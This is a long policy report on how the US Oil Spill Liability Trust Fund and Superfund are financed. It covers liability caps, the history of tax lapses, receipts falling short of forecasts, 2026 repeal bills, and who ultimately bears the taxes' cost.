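A shrimp fisherman who loses $60,000 because oil has closed his fishing grounds would normally send his claim to the responsible party first. If that party refuses to pay, or has not settled within 90 days, he can either go to court or file a claim with the Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund. Others can claim for damaged property, lost public revenue and the cost of removing oil.

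The responsible party can also ask the fund to repay what it has spent above its liability limit. It loses the limit if the spill resulted from its gross negligence, wilful misconduct or violation of certain federal safety rules. It can also lose the limit by failing to report the spill or refusing to cooperate with the response. Without the limit, it has to pay the full cost, as far as it can afford to.

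Congress has also capped the fund's own spending. The fund may pay at most $1.5 billion for one incident, including at most $750 million for natural resource damage, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 26, §9509*, a copy of the statute. Only payments for removing oil may bring the balance below $30 million. If the fund runs short, it pays claims in the order officials finally decide them, so someone with a complicated case could receive nothing after a neighbour with a simpler one has been paid in full.

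The caps were $1 billion and $500 million until Congress raised both by half in a defence law for fiscal 2023. Consumer prices had more than doubled since 1990, so the present caps are worth less than the original ones were.

### What vessel spills could cost the fund

In a study published in May 2026, the Coast Guard found 97 vessel spills since 1990 that cost more than the ship's liability limit. Together they cost about $2.9 billion. The Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund's potential share was 68.3%, or about $58.6 million a year.

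The table splits the total at the liability limits. The averages are rounded to the nearest half million dollars.

| Part of the cost | Total | Average per spill |
|---|---|---|
| Up to the liability limits | $0.92 billion | $9.5 million |
| Above the limits | $1.98 billion | $20.5 million |
| All costs | $2.9 billion | $30 million |

The fund might not have to pay the whole $1.98 billion. Some owners lose their liability limits because of how they behaved, and others may never ask for their money back. The study covers only spills that went over the limit, so the fund's share of all spill costs should be much smaller than 68.3%.

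An older GAO review looked at a wider sample of 51 spills since 1990 that had each cost more than $1 million. Responsible parties and the fund had together spent between $860 million and $1.1 billion on them, with the parties paying 72% to 78%, according to FreightWaves' *GAO recommends Coast Guard adjust oil spill cleanup liability limit*. The fund's share was about $240 million at either end of the range, which suggests that the uncertainty was mostly about what the companies had spent. GAO measured what the fund had paid, while the Coast Guard's figure is closer to the most the fund might have to pay for costs above the limits.

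Fishing vessels, cargo ships and other vessels that don't carry oil as cargo caused 87% of the 97 spills, or about 84. Tank ships and tank barges caused the other 13 or so. At the average cost per spill, the non-tank vessels would account for about $2.5 billion of the total, but their actual share could be quite different because the wreck of a large cargo ship can cost far more than a sunken fishing boat.

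The *Report on Oil Pollution Act Liability Limits* (2006) found that liability limits might be too low for tank barges and for cargo vessels that carry a lot of fuel oil. It also found that costs above the limits generally took less money from the oil spill fund than appropriations, cleanup and claims did in total.

Most of the ships whose spills exceed the liability limit are non-tank vessels from industries that do not owe the tax, although a fishing company may have paid some of it in the price of its fuel.

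### A pipeline spill above the limit

Pipeline spills, which the Coast Guard's study does not cover, can also be very expensive. In July 2010 Enbridge's Line 6B burst near Marshall, Michigan, and more than 800,000 gallons of oil ran into a creek and the Kalamazoo River. The oil sank in places, so crews had to dredge the riverbed. Enbridge later put its costs at about $1.2 billion.

The liability limit for an onshore facility was then $350 million. A company still entitled to that limit after a spill of this size could have asked the fund for the remaining $850 million, which is more than 14 years of potential vessel-spill costs at the Coast Guard's rate. The spill came from a single pipe carrying oil-sands crude, on which nobody had paid the tax.

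The claim would have fitted under the old cap of $1 billion per incident if other payments for the spill had stayed below $150 million. The cost to the fund would then have depended on whether the company had broken a federal safety rule or been grossly negligent. A fund with limits like these must be able to cover large claims, even from companies that could afford to pay.

### Is the oil spill fund large enough?

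In 2005 the Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund held $842 million, and the Coast Guard warned that it might run out in 2009, according to Marine Link's *Report on Implementation of OPA 90* (2005). The fund could pay up to $1 billion for one incident, so a single large spill could have emptied it. The balance fell to $485 million in fiscal 2006, the year the tax returned. The fund's authority to borrow up to $1 billion from the Treasury had ended in 1994.

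By the end of fiscal 2024 the balance had reached $9.6 billion, almost 20 times its low point. It has probably passed $10 billion since then, because the tax remained in force until the end of 2025 and interest alone had been covering the fund's appropriations. Even without the tax, the fund has income from interest, which was $362 million in fiscal 2024, and from a penalty settlement over the Deepwater Horizon spill, which provides $76 million a year until 2031.

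This is more than enough for ordinary spills. The interest from fiscal 2024 would cover the Coast Guard's $58.6 million a year about six times over. The balance at the end of that year would pay for six incidents at the full $1.5 billion cap, with $600 million left. Lower interest rates or a run of expensive spills would reduce this margin, but probably not quickly.

The 2010 Deepwater Horizon blowout released more than 100 million gallons of oil into the Gulf of Mexico. The Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund paid for part of the early federal response, but BP and the other responsible parties bore nearly all of the roughly $67 billion cost. At the time, the law limited an offshore operator's liability for damages to $75 million on top of the cost of removing the oil, but BP waived that limit and paid more than it required.

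If the well had belonged instead to a firm with $5 billion in assets, the firm would have gone bankrupt after paying at most that amount, even if it had lost its liability limit. The fund could have added $1.5 billion under today's cap. Fishermen, hotel owners, coastal states and federal taxpayers would have had to absorb the remaining $60.5 billion, or 90% of the cost.

Natural resource damage would have been a particular problem. BP agreed in 2016 to pay up to $8.8 billion for it, almost 12 times the fund's limit for such damage from one spill.

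A larger balance would not help these victims unless Congress also raised the cap. Even without a cap, the fund's entire $9.6 billion would have covered only about 14% of the bill. The Congressional Research Service points out that Congress could aim for a fund that handles all but the most extreme spills, since catastrophes in US waters have been rare and a fund large enough for one would be costly to build. The present fund already does this. For a disaster on the scale of Deepwater Horizon, the public still depends on the responsible party having enough money to pay.

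## How the taxes lapsed and came back

The taxes that finance the two funds have lapsed six times. Each lapse began with a sunset, the date a tax expires unless Congress renews it.

| From | What changed | Taxes in force afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| April 1981 | Superfund taxes begin | Superfund |
| October 1985 | Superfund taxes lapse | None |
| January 1987 | Superfund taxes return | Superfund |
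| January 1990 | Oil spill tax begins | Superfund and oil spill |
| January 1995 | Oil spill tax lapses | Superfund |
| January 1996 | Superfund taxes lapse | None |
| April 2006 | Oil spill tax returns | Oil spill |
| January 2018 | Oil spill tax lapses | None |
| March 2018 | Oil spill tax returns | Oil spill |
| January 2019 | Oil spill tax lapses | None |
| January 2020 | Oil spill tax returns | Oil spill |
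| July 2022 | Superfund chemical tax returns | Superfund (chemicals) and oil spill |
| January 2023 | Superfund petroleum tax returns | Superfund and oil spill |
| January 2026 | Oil spill tax lapses | Superfund |

Superfund's second lapse lasted more than 26 years. For the first ten of them the oil spill fund had no tax income either.

### A short lapse and a long one

The first Superfund taxes expired at midnight on 30 September 1985. The program had little in reserve, so EPA had already stopped work in August at 57 of the country's 850 worst waste sites, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Taxing Authority for Superfund Allowed to Lapse by Congress* (1985). The freeze left about $185 million, enough to pay staff and handle emergencies for three to six months.

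Both houses were working on a larger program. The Senate had just voted overwhelmingly for $7.5 billion over five years, nearly five times the first budget, and a House bill would have provided $10 billion. Deciding who should pay was harder. In April 1986 the committee reconciling the two bills was still stuck. *The 1985/1986 Amendments to the Comprehensive Environmental Response, Compensation, and Liability Act* (1986), a lawyer's outline from that month, cites a newsletter that attributed the delay to the dispute over financing.

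The law Congress passed in October kept the excise taxes and added the tax on corporate income, which became the largest of the three. From fiscal 1991 to fiscal 1995, the corporate tax raised $3.1 billion, the petroleum tax $2.8 billion, and the chemical tax $1.3 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's 2008 report *Superfund Taxes or General Revenues*.

All three taxes expired at the end of 1995, but this had little effect on cleanups at first because the fund had money in reserve. Its unobligated balance, the money not yet committed, peaked at $3.8 billion in 1996, and the Congressional Budget Office reported that year that the fund could last through 2000 without the taxes. The reserve also meant that members of Congress who blocked renewal did not have to answer for halted cleanups.

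The Senate Finance Committee's *Superfund Revenue Act of 1985* (1985) contains a bill that would have suspended or ended the taxes, under certain conditions, once the fund's unobligated balance passed $1.5 billion. The balance in 1996 was two and a half times that. Pausing the taxes made some sense, provided that Congress restarted them when the money ran low.

Congress restarted the oil spill tax after the Coast Guard warned that the fund might run out of money, and the tax returned in April 2006. Superfund's balance reached zero by the end of fiscal 2003, but its taxes stayed off for almost 19 more years.

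### Why renewal kept failing

By the mid-1990s lawmakers, businesses and environmental groups broadly agreed that Superfund worked badly. In 1994 industry and environmental groups negotiated a compromise on the program's most disputed rules. The Clinton administration adopted it, and the main committees of both houses approved the resulting bill. The bill failed that October because Republicans would not accept a new law before the midterm elections.

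Republicans won those elections. The new chairman of the House Ways and Means Committee, which writes tax bills, opposed reviving the taxes unless Congress also removed or changed CERCLA's liability rules. This tied a renewal that might have been routine to the hardest question in the program. Attempts in 1995 and 1996 failed because of disagreements over liability, cleanup standards and natural resource damage, according to Congressional Digest's *Superfund Reform* (1998).

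A large rewrite of the law also became less attractive with time. Openchowski explains in *Superfund in the 106th Congress* that by 1999, major changes could have delayed cleanups and set off a new round of legal costs. People who wanted the taxes back had less reason to accept liability reform in exchange.

Each year, President Clinton asked to renew the taxes. His 1998 proposal would have raised $6.5 billion over five years, and he called it a tax on polluters. FreedomWorks, a group that campaigns for lower taxes, replied in *A Toxic Recipe for Bigger Government* that renewal had nothing to do with taxing polluters and that Superfund was a monument to government waste.

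The George W. Bush administration stopped asking for the taxes. It said it too supported the "polluter pays" principle, but it defined polluters as companies connected to a particular site. Supporters of the taxes also counted industries that had profited from the chemicals. In 2005 EPA's administrator, Stephen Johnson, opposed a new tax on the chemical industry and said that responsible parties should pay, "not the taxpayers". That year Superfund's entire appropriation of $1.25 billion came from the general fund, and so from ordinary taxpayers.

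The Superfund taxes did not return in 2009 or 2010, when Democrats held the presidency and both houses of Congress, so Republican opposition does not explain the whole lapse. By then, general revenue had been paying for the program for several years, and another year without the taxes would not have stopped it.

### What the lapse did to cleanups

From fiscal 1991 to fiscal 1995, the three taxes brought in $1.45 billion a year, about two-thirds of Superfund's income, and the general fund supplied $369 million a year. After the taxes expired, Congress began to spend Superfund's balance. For fiscal 1998 it provided $1.25 billion from that balance and $250 million from the general fund, according to GAO's *Status of the Superfund Trust Fund* (1998). As the balance shrank, the general fund's share grew.

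Annual Superfund appropriations fell from about $2 billion in fiscal 1999 to $1.1 billion in fiscal 2013, in 2013 dollars, according to GAO's *Trends in Federal Funding and Cleanup of EPA's Nonfederal National Priorities List Sites* (2015). Over the same period, EPA's spending on long-term cleanup at nonfederal sites fell from about $0.7 billion to $0.4 billion.

EPA finished fewer cleanups, according to further results from the same GAO study quoted in the *Superfund 35th Anniversary Report* by CHEJ, an environmental group. EPA completed 116 long-term cleanup projects in 1999 and 73 in 2013. The number of sites where all construction finished fell from 80 a year to 13. GAO concluded that the decline in funding had led EPA to delay the start of about a third of its projects.

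The delayed starts are the best evidence that money was the problem. The fall from 80 finished sites to 13 probably overstates the effect of the money shortage, because simple sites tend to be finished first, leaving the difficult ones. A 2001 study ordered by Congress projected that many "mega sites", costing an average of $140 million each, would reach construction in the following years. GAO lists technical complexity and newly discovered contaminants among the causes of delay, along with shortages of money and staff.

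The delays affected people near the sites, although nobody can say how many sites a larger budget would have fixed. At the end of fiscal 2009, EPA knew of 75 nonfederal sites with unacceptable human exposure to contamination and 164 more where it could not tell whether exposure was unacceptable, according to GAO's *EPA's Estimated Costs to Remediate Existing Sites Exceed Current Funding Levels* (2010).

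### The missing tax and the missing money

Congress let the taxes lapse after 1995 and decided each year how much to spend on Superfund. That amount did not depend directly on whether the taxes were in force. Spending from the trust fund was discretionary and counted towards the budget caps that Congress had set in 1990, according to the Senate Finance Committee's *Superfund Reform Act of 1994* (1994). An extra dollar of tax therefore did not give EPA an extra dollar to spend, which helps to explain how the trust fund's balance could reach $3.8 billion.

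In fiscal 2002, EPA's regional offices needed $417 million for construction and the agency committed $320 million, a shortfall of $97 million. Seven sites with requests for construction money received none. The trust fund ended that year with $564 million unobligated, almost six times the shortfall. Spending that balance sooner would also have emptied it sooner, but the sites went unfunded that year because of a budget decision, while old tax receipts remained in the account.

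The shortfall grew to $175 million in fiscal 2003, when 11 more sites could not begin construction. In fiscal 2004, with the reserve gone, EPA confirmed that 19 sites were ready for construction but had not started for lack of money. The Bush administration opposed the taxes and had asked for $1.39 billion that year, including $1.1 billion from general revenue to replace them, but Congress cut the request by $132 million.

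By 2021 EPA was starting only 14 cleanups a year, down from 91 in 1999, and 37 construction projects had no funding, according to the Public Interest Network (2022), which campaigned on the issue. The infrastructure law of November 2021 then provided $3.5 billion from general revenue, and EPA announced that it could pay for the whole backlog. The chemical tax did not resume until July 2022.

General revenue could therefore have prevented the backlog that it later cleared. The lapse probably contributed to the backlog by making Superfund compete with other uses of general revenue. Supporters of the taxes had warned that this would make spending hard to maintain in deficit years, and the record after 1999 is consistent with their warning. A dedicated tax makes the program easier to defend when Congress is looking for cuts, though it doesn't guarantee the spending.

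### What changed in 2021 and 2022

Congress revived both taxes as small parts of very large laws, the chemical tax in the infrastructure law and the petroleum tax in the Inflation Reduction Act of August 2022. Neither law changed CERCLA's liability rules, which had been the issue that blocked renewal in the 1990s.

The Senate passed the infrastructure law by 69 votes to 30, with 19 Republicans in favour. It passed the Inflation Reduction Act by 51 to 50, with no Republican votes and the vice president breaking the tie. These votes are weak evidence of support for the taxes themselves, because a senator who voted for roads and bridges may have disliked the chemical tax. They do show that the taxes could pass when attached to a bill that a majority wanted.

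The Congressional Budget Office expected the chemical tax to raise almost $15 billion and the petroleum tax more than $10.5 billion, both over roughly ten years, according to *Superfund tax shortfall* (Bogardus and Borst, 2024). Congress most likely revived the taxes when it did because it needed revenue to reduce the estimated cost of large spending bills, and the rules for both taxes were already in the tax code.

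Under the old law, the chemical tax applied only while the petroleum tax did. Congress separated the two in 2021, which allowed the chemical tax to start six months before the petroleum tax. The Inflation Reduction Act lets Superfund borrow from the general fund against future tax receipts, but Superfund must repay the loans with interest by the end of 2032.

After the taxes returned, industry opposed them much as it had before. The American Chemistry Council, the main trade group for chemical makers, says the tax raises costs and will reduce US manufacturing. The American Petroleum Institute supports repeal of the petroleum tax. Environment America, a campaign group, wants Congress to raise the taxes if they don't cover the cost of cleanup. EPA's public comments have mostly been about managing the money.

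### Why the forecasts were wrong

EPA can spend each year's receipts only in the following fiscal year. For fiscal 2024 it expected $1.69 billion from chemicals and $858 million from petroleum. The first reported receipts, which the Congressional Research Service cites, were $473 million from chemicals, 72% below the forecast, and $732 million from petroleum.

Those first figures were also wrong. According to EPA, the Treasury recertified the receipts on 12 April 2024 at $760 million from chemicals and $680 million from petroleum, for a total of $1.44 billion instead of $1.2 billion. Chemical receipts were still 55% below the forecast, and petroleum receipts were 21% below it. News reports have continued to use the older total.

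The table compares the forecasts with the corrected receipts, in millions of dollars. For fiscal 2026 EPA has published only the total received.

| Fiscal year when EPA could spend the money | Chemicals: forecast | Chemicals: received | Petroleum: forecast | Petroleum: received | Total: forecast | Total: received |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 1,690 | 760 | 858 | 680 | 2,548 | 1,440 |
| 2025 | 1,150 | 557 | 1,020 | 905 | 2,170 | 1,462 |
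| 2026 | 697 | – | 895 | – | 1,592 | 1,607 |

The petroleum tax probably raised less than forecast because it started late. The receipts for fiscal 2024 came from the year that ended in September 2023, and the tax was in force for only nine months of that year. At the same pace, a full year would have produced $907 million, close to the $905 million produced the next year. If the forecasters assumed a full year, the late start would explain the entire shortfall.

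The old chemical tax raised about $265 million a year from fiscal 1991 to fiscal 1995. Congress doubled the rates in 2021, so the same tonnage would now raise about $530 million a year. Reaching a forecast of $1.69 billion would have required more than three times as much taxable material as in the early 1990s. Some growth was reasonable to expect, particularly because Congress had also made more imported substances taxable. But fiscal 2025 receipts were $557 million, close to what the old tonnage would have produced.

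The Treasury told Bogardus and Borst that such differences were "not unusual, especially for new taxes", and EPA cited limited information. A trade group for chemical distributors told them that its members were struggling with complicated IRS rules that were not yet final, and suggested that some importers might have stopped bringing in certain products. The group had not heard of any member changing its business to avoid the tax.

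Confusion among taxpayers may explain part of the first-year gap, and the $287 million upward correction to the chemical receipts is consistent with this. But confusion cannot explain much of the second-year gap, because chemical receipts fell by $203 million even though companies should have understood the tax better by then. More likely, the original estimate was far too high.

The chemical tax is due to run for nine and a half years. If receipts stay between $557 million and $760 million a year, it will raise $5.3 billion to $7.2 billion in total, less than half of the almost $15 billion that the Congressional Budget Office expected.

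The forecast for fiscal 2026 was only 1% too low, but EPA published it in June 2025, when more than eight months of the tax year had passed. The certified receipts ranged from $339 million to $484 million a quarter, according to OpenOMB. The Treasury expects $1.71 billion for fiscal 2027.

Inside Climate News' *New Jersey Leads the Nation in Superfund Sites* puts the 2025 receipts at $1.6 billion, 26% below the original projection. The 26% figure seems to compare what was collected in fiscal 2025 with a projection of what EPA could spend that year. On a consistent basis, the shortfall was 33%.

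### Tax money in place of general revenue

EPA gets the tax receipts without an annual vote, but Congress still sets the regular appropriation and reduced it as the tax money arrived. Before the taxes returned, Superfund received between $1.0 billion and $1.2 billion a year in regular appropriations, according to the Congressional Research Service. The table shows the amounts since then, in millions of dollars.

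| Fiscal year | Regular appropriation | Tax receipts available | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 538 | 1,440 | 1,978 |
| 2025 | 538 | 1,462 | 2,000 |
| 2026 | 283 | 1,607 | 1,890 |
| 2027 (requested and forecast) | 290 | 1,712 | 2,002 |

In fiscal 2026 tax receipts rose by about $145 million, but Congress cut the regular appropriation by $255 million, so EPA had about $110 million less than the year before.

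Superfund had between $690 million and $890 million more in fiscal 2026 than in the years before the taxes returned. The taxes supplied $1.6 billion, so roughly half of that money added to the program's funding and the rest replaced general revenue. After inflation, the added share would be smaller.

The regular appropriation for fiscal 2026 includes no money for long-term cleanup or the main Superfund enforcement program, according to EPA's *Fiscal Year 2027 Justification of Appropriation Estimates for the Committee on Appropriations* (2026). Both now depend on tax receipts. The White House's *Budget of the U.S. Government for Fiscal Year 2027* argues that with $1.7 billion in taxes, recoveries from responsible parties and $290 million in appropriations, "there is no need for additional funding for Superfund cleanup".

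In 2024, Representative Frank Pallone, a New Jersey Democrat who had long worked to restore the taxes, said that they were meant to supplement the program and that they would save Americans $1.2 billion that year. The same dollar of tax cannot do both, because it saves general taxpayers money only if it replaces their funding for cleanup instead of adding to it.

If the aim is to make the oil and chemical industries pay instead of the public, the taxes should replace general revenue. Some of the money also reached the sites. EPA's spending on its remedial program rose from $687 million in fiscal 2024 to just over $1 billion in fiscal 2025, although that may include money left over from the 2021 infrastructure law.

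Superfund has also arguably had more money than it can use. Susan Bodine, who ran EPA's waste office under George W. Bush, told Bogardus and Borst that the agency should worry about criticism from Congress for failing to spend what it had. The unobligated balance was $5.3 billion at the end of fiscal 2025, and the White House forecasts in its budget appendix chapter *Environmental Protection Agency* that it will reach $6.7 billion by the end of fiscal 2027. But EPA can use about $3.7 billion of the 2025 balance only at the sites whose polluters paid it, which leaves much less for orphan sites.

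At the start of fiscal 2026, EPA had $46 million left to commit from the infrastructure law's one-time $3.5 billion. With that money nearly gone and regular appropriations reduced, a new lapse could do more damage than the last one did at first, because in 1996 Superfund had a large reserve and Congress still routinely financed it every year.

### Attempts at repeal

Republicans introduced bills to repeal both taxes in 2023. Senator Ted Cruz and Representative Beth Van Duyne, both of Texas, sponsored the Chemical Tax Repeal Act. Senator John Barrasso of Wyoming and Representative Mike Carey of Ohio sponsored the Pay Less at the Pump Act, which would have repealed the petroleum tax. Democrats controlled the Senate, and neither bill became law. Pallone predicted that Republicans would try again if they won full control of Congress, and they won it in November 2024.

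Barrasso and Carey reintroduced their bill in February 2026 (Borst, 2026, *Republicans revive quest to repeal Superfund oil tax*). The Pay Less at the Pump Act of 2026 would end the Superfund tax on crude oil and imported petroleum products. Its sponsors say it would lower petrol prices and supply-chain costs. It went to the Senate Finance Committee on 12 February (Bennett-Steele, 2026, *Lankford backs bill that would cut oil tax for Superfund cleanup*). James Lankford, a cosponsor, represents Oklahoma, where the Tar Creek site still has 30 million tons of mining waste.

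The bill is S. 3863 in the Senate. The summary in Congress Docket's *A bill to amend the Internal Revenue Code of 1986* dates the repeal from 1 January 2026, which would make it retroactive. The summary's statement that the bill would also end the tax on chemicals appears to be a mistake, since the rate the bill would abolish applies only to petroleum and the chemical tax no longer depends on that rate.

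Repealing the petroleum tax would remove about $900 million a year, more than half of Superfund's tax income. EPA would have about $980 million a year if the chemical tax raised the forecast amount and the regular appropriation stayed at its 2026 level. That is close to what it had before the taxes returned, when the backlog built up. Congress could make up the difference from general revenue, as it could have after 1995.

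When Inside Climate News reported on the bill in 2026, Congress had scheduled no hearing or vote. One obstacle may be the budget, because Congress has made the taxes harder to repeal by cutting the regular appropriation. In its plan for fiscal 2027, the Republican administration counts on $1.7 billion in Superfund taxes and uses them to justify a low appropriation. Bodine said in 2024 that without the taxes, congressional committees would have to take the money from other programs.

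The petroleum tax also has the advantage of no expiration date. Opponents would have to pass a law to end it, whereas in 1995 they only had to block its renewal. The oil spill tax did have an expiration date, and it lapsed at the end of 2025. Had it continued at 9 cents a barrel, it would have raised about $480 million a year, based on the number of barrels subject to the Superfund tax in fiscal 2024.

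That lapse puts little immediate pressure on Congress, because the oil spill fund has billions of dollars in reserve and the Coast Guard's emergency money does not depend on the tax. Superfund was in a similar position in 1996. Its chemical tax will lapse after 31 December 2031 unless Congress renews it.

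## Who bore the cost of the taxes

A few dozen large companies have paid most of the taxes, but they probably passed most of the cost on to their customers through price increases too small to notice. This weakens the usual argument for the taxes, that they make the oil and chemical industries pay for pollution.

### The companies that sent the payments

From April 1981 to September 1985, 1,077 businesses reported $1.18 billion in environmental taxes. Five of them owed almost a third of it, an average of more than $76 million each, according to Belal's *Environmental Taxes, 1981-85*, an IRS study of the tax returns. Belal's *Environmental Taxes, 1981-84* shows that 40 companies had reported 78% of the tax by the end of 1984. The other 975 averaged about $220,000 each over nearly four years.

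Two later IRS studies, Mahler's *Environmental Excise Taxes, 1990* and Boroshok's *Environmental Excise Taxes, 1991*, show that payments were about as concentrated in the 1990s. Both studies also count the oil spill tax.

| Period | Businesses reporting tax | Share from the top five | Share from the largest payers |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 1981 to September 1985 | 1,077 | 32% | 54% (top 14) |
| 1990 | 754 | 29% | More than half (top 15) |
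| 1991 | 769 | 31% | 53% (top 15) |

One reason is that few firms make the chemicals that raise the most money. Ethylene accounted for more than a quarter of all the tax in the early 1980s, and only 47 companies reported it. For sulfuric acid, 114 companies paid the tax, but it raised less than 1% of the total.

The burden has moved from chemicals towards oil. Petroleum supplied 15% of the tax in the early 1980s. After Congress raised the petroleum rate in 1987, petroleum supplied about 45% of Superfund's tax revenue, chemicals 20% and the corporate income tax 35%, according to Industrial Economics' *Economic Impacts of Superfund Taxes* (1994), a consultants' report for EPA. Petroleum supplied 62% of the receipts that EPA could spend in fiscal 2025. The same kinds of company owe the taxes today, so a small number of them probably still send the government most of the money.

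### From the refinery to the pump

It is harder to say who finally bore the cost. *Footing the Bill for Superfund Cleanups* (Probst, Fullerton and colleagues, 1995) says that public understanding of who actually bears Superfund's costs is poor.

A company can pass a tax on most easily when its competitors owe the same tax and its customers have no untaxed substitute. In a competitive market, the buyers' share of a small tax depends on how strongly each side responds to price:

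buyers' share = supply response ÷ (supply response + demand response)

The response of sellers or buyers is the percentage change in the quantity they sell or buy when the price changes by 1%. If a 1% rise in price leads sellers to offer 1% more and buyers to buy 0.2% less, buyers bear 1 ÷ (1 + 0.2), or 83%, of the tax.

Gasoline sold in the United States fits these conditions well. The petroleum tax applies at the same rate to domestic crude, imported crude and imported fuel, so drivers can't avoid it by buying gasoline refined abroad. Refiners would also struggle to pass the cost back to American oil producers, who can export their crude without paying the tax. US refineries probably absorb more of the cost on fuel they export, because it competes with fuel from foreign refineries that don't owe the tax.

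A barrel holds 42 gallons, so a tax of 18 cents a barrel comes to 0.43 cents a gallon if refiners pass on the whole tax and spread it evenly over everything they make. Someone who buys 600 gallons a year would pay $2.57 of the tax.

Repealing the petroleum tax would probably lower gasoline prices, as the sponsors of the 2026 repeal bill claim, but by less than half a cent a gallon. Even if refiners recovered the whole tax from gasoline, which is roughly half of their output from a barrel, the saving would be less than a cent a gallon. The tax is also smaller than the average daily price movement of 30 cents a barrel that American officials cited to the GATT panel in 1987.

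When the oil spill tax lapsed recently, refiners saved about a fifth of a cent a gallon, an amount drivers could hardly have noticed.

### Chemicals and foreign competition

When Congress first set the chemical rates in 1980, it capped each at 2% of the chemical's estimated wholesale price. Industrial Economics found that the tax was still generally below 2% of prices in the early 1990s and judged that producers were likely to pass it on to consumers.

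That is plausible, because the tax on imports and the exemption for exports protect American chemical makers from untaxed competition. A plastics maker that switches from domestic to imported ethylene or polyethylene resin still pays a price that includes the tax.

This protection weakens further down the supply chain because the tax on imported substances covers resins but not finished goods. Suppose an American factory and a foreign one both make one-kilogram plastic buckets. At $9.74 a ton, the tax on the ethylene in the American bucket is about one cent, while there is no such tax on the foreign bucket. If the foreign bucket sells for $5, the American maker has to give up a cent of profit, pay its workers or suppliers less, or charge 0.2% more.

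The list of taxable imports can also have gaps. After the tax returned, the IRS had at one point added 151 substances to the 50 named in the law but had published rates for only 121 of them, according to the law firm Bergeson & Campbell. The published rates ran from $1.49 to $23.65 a ton. Without a published rate, importers would have had to calculate the tax themselves, and a US competitor could not easily check the result.

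### The industry's estimate

Before the chemical tax returned, the American Chemistry Council said the tax could cost the industry $1.211 billion a year and put more than a thousand jobs at risk, according to the tax software company Avalara. That cost estimate is 59% more than the $760 million the chemical taxes supplied for fiscal 2024, and more than double the $557 million for fiscal 2025.

The Council could have seen from older tax data that its figure was high. Boroshok's *Environmental Excise Taxes, 1994-1995* reports 1995 receipts, after refunds, of $310 million from chemicals and $17 million from imported substances. Doubling the rates would have raised about $655 million on the same tonnage, so reaching the Council's $1.211 billion would have required 85% more taxed tonnage. The Council may have expected that growth or included costs other than the tax.

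Still, the Council came closer than EPA did with its forecast of $1.69 billion for fiscal 2024, even though the trade group had a reason to exaggerate the cost.

The estimate also does not show how much the industry would lose. The Council warned that for some chemicals the tax could exceed the profit margin, which is possible if producers can't raise their prices. A chemical that sells for $500 a ton at a margin of 1% earns $5 a ton, so a tax of $9.74 a ton would turn the profit into a loss. But if customers pay the tax through higher prices, the producer keeps most of its margin. The same dollar of tax can't come out of both profits and higher consumer prices, although opponents of the tax often warn about both.

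### How a small tax spreads through the economy

Almost every business buys fuel, plastic or transport, so the cost of these taxes spreads far beyond refineries and chemical plants. Fullerton's *Why Have Separate Environmental Taxes?* (1996) estimated this spread with an input-output model, which uses data on what each industry buys from every other.

As a basic rule, an industry's price equals the cost of its inputs, including any tax on them, plus its wages and profits. Suppose a refinery spends 60 cents on crude for every dollar of fuel it sells. Fullerton calculated that the Superfund and oil spill taxes together were 0.69% of the price of crude, so they would raise this refinery's costs by 0.41%. A trucking firm that spends 20 cents of each dollar on fuel would then need to charge 0.08% more, and a farm that spends 5 cents of each dollar on trucking would need to charge 0.004% more.

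The refinery also buys trucking, so each price depends on the others. Fullerton grouped 479 industries into 41 and solved for all 41 prices at once. The taxes applied directly to nine of the inputs, but every price rose. The table shows some of the results.

| Industry | Tax rate on its product | Increase in its price before that tax |
|---|---|---|
| Petroleum-related products | None | 2.20% |
| Petroleum refining | 6.94% | 1.08% |
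| Transportation | 1.26% | 0.86% |
| Organic chemicals | 0.98% | 0.66% |
| Inorganic chemicals | 0.31% | 0.64% |
| Wood preserving | None | 0.52% |
| Agricultural products | None | 0.28% |
| Real estate | None | 0.05% |

These increases are much larger than the Superfund taxes alone would have caused, because Fullerton also included other taxes, such as those on gasoline, diesel, coal, tyres and air travel. In 1992 the gasoline and diesel taxes raised $18.8 billion, while Superfund's three excise taxes raised $822 million. The pattern of the increases is more informative than their size. Congress taxed a few products, and the cost spread to almost everything, including farm goods and textiles.

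Fullerton assumed that companies pass the taxes on to customers, so his model can't show whether they do. He treated every industry as competitive, kept wages and returns on investment fixed, and did not let firms switch to untaxed inputs. He also assumed that foreign goods are imperfect substitutes for American ones. If they were perfect substitutes and entered untaxed, an American producer that raised its price would lose all its customers, so the producer, its workers or its suppliers would have to bear the tax. The bucket maker is closer to that situation than the refiner.

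If companies passed on all of the $1.46 billion available for fiscal 2025, the cost would average about $11 per American household, though foreign customers would pay some of it instead.

Fullerton and Tsang (1993), in *Environmental Costs Paid by the Polluter or the Beneficiary?*, used an input-output model to compare how different tax rules affect the prices of goods. They found that the Superfund taxes raised prices by only a small fraction of the increase needed to cover the full cost of controlling hazardous waste. They also found that the taxes did not raise the prices of the goods associated with the most pollution.

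This second result is easier to understand given that Superfund sites often contain toxic by-products of manufacturing rather than the taxed chemicals themselves. According to Fullerton, the toxicity depends on what firms do with the chemicals. He listed wood preserving separately in his later model because it is involved in a number of contaminated sites. The price of wood preserving rose by 0.52%, less than the price of transportation, and the industry owed no tax on its own product.

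### The cost of collecting a small tax

Companies also spend time working out how much tax they owe. Much of this work is the same whether the rate is high or low, because a company has to measure its taxable barrels or tons either way. The compliance cost per dollar raised therefore tends to be high when the rate is low.

Fullerton found an extreme example of high compliance costs in Superfund's corporate income tax. A survey of 365 large corporations had suggested that being subject to the alternative minimum tax, which used much the same measure of income as the Superfund tax, added about $265,330 a year to a company's compliance costs. In 1990, 1,952 companies with more than $250 million in assets paid the Superfund tax but not the minimum tax. If each spent that extra amount to comply with the Superfund tax, together they spent $518 million, about as much as the tax raised from all corporations.

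That estimate leaves out 10,247 other payers, most of them smaller. But a company has much less reason to hire tax planners for a 0.12% tax than for the 20% minimum tax. The true figure could be well below $518 million and still be high for a tax that raised so little.

The excise taxes were probably much cheaper to comply with, especially the one on petroleum. The table uses Fullerton's figures for 1992.

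| Superfund tax | Payers | Revenue | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petroleum | 341 | $552.9 million | $1.6 million |
| Chemicals | 452 | $252.2 million | $558,000 |
| Imported substances | 138 | $16.5 million | $120,000 |

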